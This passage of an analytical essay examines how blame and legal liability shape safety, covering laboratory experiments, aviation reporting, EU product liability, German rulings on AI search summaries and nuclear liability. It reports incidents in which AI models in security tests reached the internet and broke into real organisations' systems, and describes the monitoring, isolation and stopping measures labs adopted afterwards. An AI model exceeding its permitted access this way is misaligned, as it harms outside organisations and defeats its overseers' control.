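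In this situation, sharing the blame can improve the decision. If the company that made the system takes three quarters of the blame for any deaths, the regulator's expected blame for approval falls to 0.75, and approving becomes the safer choice for the regulator. Sharing blame can make a developer too careless, but it may also make a regulator less timid, so whether it does harm depends partly on who would otherwise have been blamed.

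Some evidence suggests that fear of criticism affects regulators' decisions. Leaver (2009), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, argues that officials who otherwise want to serve the public will make poor decisions to keep interest groups quiet and hide their own mistakes. Data from the commissions that regulate American utilities fit this account better than the rival theory that regulators serve the companies they oversee. The study does not measure the benefits the public lost through excess caution, so it supports only part of the argument.

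Leaver's account also suggests that officials who fear criticism avoid whichever complaint would be loudest, which does not always make them cautious. When companies were complaining about the cost of the AI Act, for example, this bias favoured postponing its duties for high-risk systems. Excess caution is more likely where an agency must approve each product, because it can be blamed for approving one that fails.

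A regulator can avoid blame more thoroughly by not taking charge of a technology at all. Once an agency says that AI companions or driverless taxis fall within its powers, people will ask what it did about each accident. Maor (2010), in *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims*, uses the history of the US Food and Drug Administration to examine when agencies claim authority over a new technology. Maor suggests that they are most likely to do so when their reputation is at stake, which happens when new information shows that the expected harm is more serious, or when a rival agency tries to take charge or fails to do so when the law requires it to.

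If that is right, an agency may hold back while the danger is still uncertain, which is when rules would be cheapest to follow. Ofcom's statement about the limits of its power over chatbots does not prove such reluctance, because the law did set those limits. The delay in naming authorities under the AI Act could also have more ordinary causes, such as a lack of money or staff. But a national agency that volunteered would have had to work with unfinished standards and few trained staff, and people would have blamed it first when something went wrong.

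## Evidence on whether blame improves safety

The models of shared blame assume that people dislike blame and try to avoid it, that the total amount of blame is roughly fixed, and that one party's safety work can replace another's. Economists and political scientists have tested parts of this using laboratory experiments, comparisons of countries and American accident records. Almost none of their work concerns AI companies. The evidence on those companies is a few cases from 2026 in which a company changed its practices after a failure.

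### Delegation in the laboratory

*Shifting the Blame: On Delegation and Responsibility* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) reports an experiment with students in Zurich. In each group of four, player A chose between a fair split of 20 points, with 5 for everyone, and an unfair split, with 9 each for A and player B and 1 each for two receivers. In some versions A could hand the decision to B. In some versions a receiver could give up one point to deduct up to seven points from the other players, and the paper uses these deductions as a measure of responsibility.

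When player A chose the unfair split directly, A lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When A delegated the choice to player B and B chose the unfair split, A lost only 1.31 points and B lost 3.96. Many players in A's role seem to have expected this, because they delegated far more often when a receiver could punish them.

| Could A delegate? | Could a receiver punish? | Groups | A delegated | Split ended up unfair |
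|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 34 | n/a | 65% |
| No | Yes | 32 | n/a | 38% |
| Yes | No | 35 | 17% | 80% |
| Yes | Yes | 36 | 56% | 39% |

The threat of punishment cut unfair splits by about 40% when A had to decide and by half when A could delegate to B. This is good evidence that people behave better when they expect blame. Unfair splits were about as common with delegation as without it (39% and 38%), although A escaped most of the punishment. B faced it instead and was equally free to choose the fair split. Shifting blame may do little harm if the person who receives it can act on it. But the experiment had few groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

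Blame can also shift to people who cannot act on it. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports an extension in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Receivers still punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player chose directly. This arrangement resembles a moral crumple zone.

Using an intermediary does not always protect a decision-maker from blame. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce a decision that somebody else had made. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson, rather than the decision-maker, announced an unfair decision. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. A company may therefore gain nothing by sending a press officer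 to explain a failure.

Bartling and Fischbacher's figures are also relevant to whether the total amount of blame is fixed. Together, A and B lost about 5.0 points when A chose the unfair split and 5.3 when B did, so delegation moved the blame without adding much to it. The design encouraged that result, since a receiver could deduct at most seven points and many deducted all seven.

The total shrank in another version, where A could delegate to a computerised die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time. A lost 2.98 points when the die produced an unfair split, compared with 4.64 for choosing it directly, and B received hardly any of the difference. The die is a very crude stand-in for an AI system, but the result suggests that some blame disappears when a person hands a decision to a device. Most of the blame stayed with A, as it did with the judge who followed an algorithm in the experiments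 by Ozer and colleagues.

### Clear responsibility and corruption

If fear of blame disciplines politicians, they should behave better where voters can see who is in charge. Margit Tavits's *Clarity of responsibility and corruption* (2007) compared countries and found less corruption where institutions made responsibility clearer. Leslie Schwindt-Bayer and Tavits later extended the comparison to 76 countries between 1990 and 2010 and again found a statistically significant link, according to Rice University's *Rice political scientist examines political corruption in new book* (2017).

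In surveys from more than 20 countries and an experiment in the United States, people were less likely to vote for the governing party when corruption was high and responsibility was clear. The incentive argument depends most on whether politicians then behave better because they fear losing votes, and Rice University describes the evidence for this as preliminary. Countries with clear responsibility may also have stronger courts or a freer press, which could reduce corruption on their own.

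The corruption studies make it plausible that clear responsibility would improve AI oversight, but the effect could be much weaker, because it is probably easier to blame politicians for corruption than for poor safety. Ministers know when they take a bribe, and voters who learn of it can tell it was wrong without an expert's help. But a minister who leaves an AI regulator short of staff may never find out whether this contributed to an accident.

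### Shared liability and accidental deaths

American states have provided a more direct test of shared liability. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all the compensation from any one wrongdoer, while under several liability each wrongdoer pays only its own share. Suppose a court finds an uninsured driver 90% at fault for a crash that causes a $1 million loss, and a city with a broken road sign 10% at fault. The city may have to pay the whole $1 million under the first rule but only $100,000 under the second. Most states have abandoned or limited joint and several liability.

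*Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, 2012) found that accidental deaths fell after these reforms. They should have risen if smaller shares made people careless. The paper's theoretical model allows for either result, depending on whether anyone can observe how much care each party took and on how the parties' actions combine to cause the harm.

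Research on hospitals also suggests that liability can improve safety. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a review, describes a study by Iizuka that used American hospital records from 1994 to 2007. Preventable complications fell where states had reformed joint and several liability, a change the review links to greater accountability for doctors. But complications rose where states had capped punitive damages or let courts hear that the patient had already received money from another source. Both reforms reduce what a careless doctor or hospital can lose.

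These results are consistent with each other if liability works best when it falls on whoever was careless. Under joint and several liability, a patient who can collect everything from a rich hospital has little reason to pursue the doctor, so the cost falls on the party with money, who may not be the party most at fault. When each pays only its own share, the patient has more reason to prove the doctor's fault. The fraud checker model differs, because the best arrangement there was to blame one party that could do the safety work.

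The fall in deaths may have other explanations. Lower liability costs may have made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, in which case fewer people would die even if nobody took more care. States also often passed several legal reforms together, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one.

These findings may not carry over to AI supply chains. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists generally favour joint and several liability where one party can supervise the others, as a main contractor does on a building site, but may prefer separate shares where the parties act independently. Strangers who collide on a road act independently, but a company that builds an AI agent out of other firms' models and tools is more like the main contractor, so joint and several liability might still produce more care in its case.

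### How fear of blame can hide mistakes

The opposing case is that blame may make each individual more careful while making the whole system more dangerous. The person who made a mistake is often the only one who knows about it, and a culture that punishes mistakes gives that person a reason to keep quiet. If they do, nobody else can fix the problem, and the next person makes the same mistake.

Aviation learned this from experience. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and approach chart. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake and reported it to their company, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

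NASA has run the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rules, normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA runs the system because pilots were unlikely to confess to the FAA, which could suspend their licences.

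Similarly, Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The American NTSB follows this principle, as it did when it investigated the Uber crash in Tempe.

In 2001, Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report safety problems, but kept the reports confidential and did not punish controllers for making them. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international group of aviation safety specialists, controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of the new system, up from 15 the year before. Such a large increase almost certainly means that most problems had gone unreported under the old rules. The figures don't show how many accidents the extra reports prevented.

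Aviation still assigns blame, though. Passengers' families can sue airlines and manufacturers, regulators can punish recklessness, and reporters focus on the pilots in headlines, as they did after the Air France crash. Aviation separates the search for causes from punishment. Its record therefore supports protecting honest reports, but does not show that a company would stay careful if nobody could hold it responsible.

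Fear of blame may also lead staff to write records that protect them instead of explaining what happened, or to refuse a useful system. A radiologist might find more tumours with AI but avoid it because the software logs every warning she overrides. Such reactions are plausible, but the evidence for AI is anecdotal and mixed. The school therapist who spoke to *The New Yorker* was more willing to follow the software because he feared liability.

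### What AI incident reports reveal

AI failures can be even harder for outsiders to detect than a pilot's error. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs searched, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the real systems of three organisations.

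The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which they attack a made-up target to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had incorrectly told them that they had no internet access. In the most serious incident, a model attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents were in April. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

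Anthropic could therefore have kept quiet, at least for a while. Its disclosure brought unwelcome publicity, including PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), and an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. That entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), classifies the case from a news article about the company's announcement. A monitor built on press coverage cannot count incidents that a company finds and hides, so nobody can tell from it whether fear of blame is suppressing reports.

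The incident also bears on the assumption that one party's safety work can replace another's. Irregular, an outside firm, provided the test environment. The machines had internet access because the two companies misunderstood each other, and Anthropic writes that checks by either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Both left this gap open, as the models of shared effort predict, but apparently because each misunderstood the set-up, not because either had calculated its share of the blame. Making one company clearly responsible for the check would have helped in either case.

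### What OpenAI changed after the break-in

OpenAI described its first changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. Immediately after the incident, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. Later, for two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

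OpenAI also changed how it watches and contains its models:

- *Isolation.* Code written by a model must run in a more tightly sealed environment, and breaking into one service should no longer be enough to reach the internet.
- *Monitoring.* Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Previously, OpenAI had not monitored all the training and testing runs in which models used tools.
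- *Stopping.* If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should complete structured safety documents before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. In November, the company announced that it now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

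The changes are substantial, and OpenAI writes that the security work caused great cost and delay to its research. The account of these changes comes almost entirely from the company, and press reports such as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* mainly relay its announcement. The early measures did not fully work. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November post, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models again, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

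### Anthropic as a comparison

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its search found the first suspicious records. It promised to monitor test records more continuously, check its suppliers more rigorously and give METR, an independent evaluator, all the transcripts to review. The company took these steps before anyone outside had blamed it for its own incidents.

Anthropic acted before anyone had blamed it for the incidents. It may have done so because OpenAI's disclosure revealed a risk that both companies shared. It may also have expected criticism if somebody else discovered the incidents first, which is how fear of blame is supposed to work. Either motive would lead to the same behaviour, so the timing alone does not show whether fear of blame played a part.

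Anthropic described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", in which engineers ask what allowed a failure instead of who caused it. It wrote that it was fixing the problems as if the responsibility were its alone. The same announcement also lists ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's. For example, Anthropic's models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software flaw. Anthropic also judged its own case to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. These distinctions are relevant to preventing a repeat, but they also reduce Anthropic's blame relative to its competitor's, so an organisation can use a no-blame method internally and still compete over blame in public.

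### Other reasons for the changes

Blame is only one possible reason OpenAI slowed development of Astra, then an unreleased model. The company said that by early August it had preliminary evidence that Astra might be able to carry out the most dangerous class of cyberattack. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was slowing the model down for this reason. OpenAI's safety policy already set a threshold for such abilities, so it might have slowed development even without the break-in.

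Regulation was also pushing in the same direction before July. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to explain how its practices matched new legal requirements in California and the EU. The threat of lawsuits must have grown after the break-in, but the first changes came before California's subpoena at the end of September. California sued on 16 November, probably too late to have shaped the measures that OpenAI's post on managing risk described as already in place two days later.

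Staff departures and a shortage of computing power may also have mattered. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and reports that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of capacity. Such a shortage gives a company a commercial reason to postpone a large training run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, which would keep OpenAI from falling behind.

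OpenAI would also have had a reason to improve containment even if the incident had never become public, because agents that can escape a test environment might steal or damage its own research. Customers who trust it with their data would want better containment too, but a customer who leaves because of a scandal is partly acting on blame, so the two explanations overlap.

To isolate the effect of blame, one would need to know what OpenAI would have done if the same break-in had stayed private. The closest comparison is with Anthropic, but the two incidents differed in seriousness, and both companies were reacting to the same news. Collecting more famous cases, such as X's restriction of Grok after the outcry over its images, does not help. Cases become famous because people blamed somebody, so a list of them leaves out the failures that drew little attention, which are needed for comparison.

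### The missing figures on AI safety spending

The incentive argument is about spending, and hardly any figures exist. The most useful is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. But OpenAI has not published what proportion of its work this covers, so the estimate is little help in judging the total budget. There is also no published figure from before July to compare it with.

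AI companies do not report safety spending using a common definition. One might count all security work, another only research on how models behave, and a third might include tests it would have run anyway to improve the product. Without comparable figures for several firms over several years, researchers cannot tell whether spending rises after a failure that attracts blame, whether it stays high once the news coverage ends, or whether firms that share responsibility with many suppliers spend less. Researchers would also need records of incidents and near misses to judge how much the spending improved safety.

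## Laws that fix responsibility before a failure

Lawmakers have to act without those spending figures, but they can decide in advance who will be responsible for a failure. A law can change the share of the loss a company expects to bear, the evidence victims can obtain, or the number of parties they can sue.

### The EU's new product liability rules

Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they took care. The new version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends this strict liability to software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

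The Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from the company that made the product and from the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most leading AI developers are, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. These parties are jointly and severally liable.

Suppose a household robot injures a tenant because its vision software is faulty, and she loses €60,000. She can collect the full amount from the robot's maker, which can then try to recover money from the software company under national law. This protects her if the software company is bankrupt. The rule does less to improve safety, because the two companies still divide a fixed loss, as the four actors did in the fraud checker model. A small software company can also agree with the robot's maker that the maker will not seek repayment,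 although no contract can reduce what the software company owes the victim. EU lawmakers allowed such agreements to support small firms, but the agreements also give those firms less reason to test their code.

The bigger change for AI concerns evidence. A claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- *Disclosure.* Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
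- *Broken rules and obvious faults.* The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
- *Complexity.* If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

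The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The one about broken safety rules will be of little help at first to claimants in AI cases, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The directive also closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap where compensation is concerned. Under its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise through updates under its control. It can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although a member state may abolish this defence for certain products. A developer could hardly use this defence for a type of failure that researchers have already described, such as a chatbot making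 up facts.

### Losses that the rules leave out

Under the directive, people but not companies can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss of private data. Financial loss alone does not count, nor does discrimination or a breach of privacy. In the invented city, a household that went four months without benefits could not use the directive to recover the money. A household member diagnosed with depression by a doctor after the fraud letter might have a claim against the vendor.

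The same limit applies to AI agents that spend money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The bank JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

A directive also needs a national law to put it into effect, because it binds governments rather than companies. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austrian victims will probably have to rely on the old rules until parliament acts.

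### The liability directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault. It might have helped people whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as applicants rejected by a biased hiring system, where national law allows compensation. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists its main provisions: less demanding proof requirements, court orders for AI providers to disclose evidence, and a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

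Making it easier for victims to prove their case can change a company's incentives even if damages stay the same. Suppose only one firm can make the fraud checker safer, and it expects to pay for one failure in five because victims can rarely do so. In the earlier model, a one-in-five chance of paying has the same effect as a 20% share of the blame, so the firm does no safety work and the probability of failure stays at 50%. If better evidence raised its chance of paying to three in five, the probability of failure would fall to about 17%.

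The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and it published the formal withdrawal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argued that the directive would have produced different rules in each member state. A European Parliament committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The technology industry had also pressed for simpler rules.

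American pressure may have played a part too. The announcement came after the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation in a speech in Paris. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

The argument resumed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a parliamentary debate in October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. The Product Liability Directive does not fully cover these stages, because a company can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market.

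Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Virkkunen had said much the same at a summit in Dublin that month.

Withdrawing the directive left 27 national laws on fault in place, which weakens Virkkunen's objection about fragmented rules. Kokalari confuses duties with compensation, since a regulator can fine a company under the AI Act without a victim receiving anything. Opponents have a better argument that the new product liability rules and the AI Act's high-risk duties have yet to take effect, so nobody knows how large the remaining gap will be.

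### How the AI Act divides duties

The AI Act assigns duties before anything goes wrong. It uses the term "provider" for a company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The main duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems are as follows.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Assess and reduce risks, test the system, write technical documentation, build in automatic records and ways for people to intervene | Assign trained staff with the authority to oversee the system; public bodies also assess its effects on people's rights |
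| During use | Monitor performance, correct faults, report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, watch for risks and warn the provider, keep the records it controls for at least six months |
| Towards people affected | Give the deployer clear instructions | Tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them and, on request, explain its role |

In the invented city, these rules would make it harder to blame the caseworker. They require the city to give her the training and authority to oversee the system, and the two minutes she has for each flag suggest that the city did not take that duty seriously.

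A deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the city bought a general-purpose chatbot and used it to score benefit claims, the city would be the provider of the resulting system. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to give the city information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In that case, the city would have a provider's duties without the documents it needed to carry them out.

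The rule places responsibility on whoever made the last important decision about the design, but it can discourage improvements. A city that noticed the mix-ups might avoid retraining the software on local records, because a substantial change would make the city responsible for the whole system.

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models takes the same approach inside companies. Under the code, providers of the riskiest models have to say who oversees each risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is effective. They also have to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). After the crash in Tempe, investigators blamed Uber's self-driving division without naming the managers who had made the decisions.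 A company that followed the code would have a document listing those roles.

### Duties without records

An organisation that is legally required to explain a decision often lacks the technical records to do so. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot writes that a typical AI-assisted decision comes from a chain of models, data sources, software services and human choices, often controlled by different companies. A business may log what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but not which version of the model produced the answer, which documents the system retrieved or which settings shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that passed a test may later behave differently.

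The Product Liability Directive solves only part of this problem. It lets courts order a defendant to disclose evidence it holds, but does not cover evidence held by third parties. A patient who sues only the maker of a diagnostic app may be unable to get the records of the company that supplied its model. She can also sue that company as the maker of a component, but only if the component was defective.

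If nobody kept the records, a disclosure order produces nothing. The claimant can then rely on the easier standard of proof for complex cases. The directive also presumes a defect if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires, which gives companies a reason to build one. No such requirement applies to most AI systems yet.

### A German court and Google's summaries

In January 2026, Google's search box suggested the word "scam" to people who typed the name of a German publisher's online shop. Above the search results, an AI-written summary described the shop as known for dubious practices and linked it to unrelated companies. One page the summary cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

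The publisher and a subsidiary complained in February, and Google asked for more information. On 28 May a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. The press reported the ruling in June.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and that sensible users knew to check AI answers against the links. The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement because it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The judges accepted that users could check the links but held that this did not excuse the company, just as a newspaper is responsible for a false headline that readers could correct by reading on. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every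 source.

The court also considered what would happen if Google were liable only for obvious violations. The publisher could not sue the linked websites, because they had not made the false statements, and Google could ignore any falsehood that took some effort to check, so nobody would be liable for the summary. The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment often shifted blame from the AI to users and victims, but the Munich court refused to do so.

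The ruling leaves Google as the only company responsible. It required Google to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, which Google could not do. The ruling has less effect on Google's expected losses, because the publisher sought an injunction, not damages.

The judgment is an interim order from a lower court. Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and in July Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* still listed the injunction as in force. Other German courts have dealt with similar questions:

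- *Berlin.* On 1 June a regional court held that Google's AI text about cheap alternatives to a perfume brand was not Google's own use of the trademark. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that this text stayed close to its sources, unlike the one in Munich.
- *Aachen.* A regional court barred Google from repeating false answers that had given a doctor another professor's criminal conviction, as Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reported in October.
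- *Hamm.* A higher regional court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice in a related case, which may settle the question for the whole country, according to Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*.

In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier supports the Munich approach. He argues that a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee, because otherwise it could escape liability by replacing staff with software. Air Canada tried to avoid liability for a discount its chatbot had promised a customer by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but it lost.

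Schneier also estimates that Google produces about 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. This is probably too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Even if the number were much smaller, being liable for every error would be expensive, and Google might respond by withdrawing useful summaries along with the bad ones.

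### Making one party answer for everything

Nuclear law goes much further and places all liability for an accident on the plant's operator, a principle lawyers call channelling. Most countries with nuclear power follow it through treaties, such as the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, or through national law. If radiation harms people outside the plant, the operator has to pay even if it was careful. Victims cannot sue the reactor's designer or the supplier of a faulty valve. The Product Liability Directive does not apply to accidents that these treaties cover.

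Channelling dates from the 1950s, when suppliers feared that one accident could bankrupt them. It also let insurers put all their money behind a single policy instead of covering dozens of companies for the same accident. Operators must carry insurance or other financial security, and many countries cap what they can owe. If the damage exceeds the operator's cover, the state may add public money. Under the current Paris rules, operators must cover at least €700 million, and a linked treaty adds public funds to bring the total to €1.5 billion.

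Channelling liability to AI developers would give victims one defendant and spare them from proving who was at fault. In the fraud checker model, failure was much less likely when one party that could do the safety work bore the whole loss than when four parties shared it equally. The best candidates for bearing the whole loss are the few companies that train the most capable models. The break-in at Hugging Face is an easy case because OpenAI both built and ran the agents.

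Most AI failures fit the nuclear model less well. A reactor has one operator, who controls nearly everything on the site. An AI developer may have thousands of customers and know little about how they use its model. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, since they have few past AI disasters to learn from. A cap on liability would further weaken the developer's incentive to prevent failures, because the developer would behave like a company that could not pay for the whole loss.

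The main objection is that channelling liability to one party removes everyone else's financial incentive to prevent failures. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, thousands of people sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the plant's reactors. Japanese courts rejected the claims because the law made only the plant's operator liable. If AI developers paid for every failure, a hospital would have less reason to train its staff and a city less reason to give caseworkers enough time. This matters most where a single weak safeguard can cause a failure.

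Defenders of channelling can reply that the liable party has a strong reason to supervise the others. A nuclear operator can inspect a supplier's work and refuse to buy from it, and regulators check suppliers too. An AI developer could similarly cut off careless customers, but a small city has no such power over OpenAI. If lawmakers made one party bear all the liability, the developer would therefore usually be a better choice than the deployer. Suppliers and customers could also still lose their reputations, because channelling does not stop the public from blaming them.

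Lawmakers could restore some of the missing incentive by letting the operator recover money from a careless supplier. India did so in 2010, and foreign reactor makers were reluctant to sell there for years. AI companies might react the same way to a law that exposed them to unlimited claims from their customers.

A narrower version would channel liability to developers only for catastrophes that begin with the model itself, require developers to insure against them, and leave deployers liable for everyday harms. Courts would still have to decide which kind of failure had occurred. If an AI agent damaged a power grid after a customer had switched off its safeguards, the developer and the customer would argue over who caused the damage, and channelling is meant to prevent that dispute.
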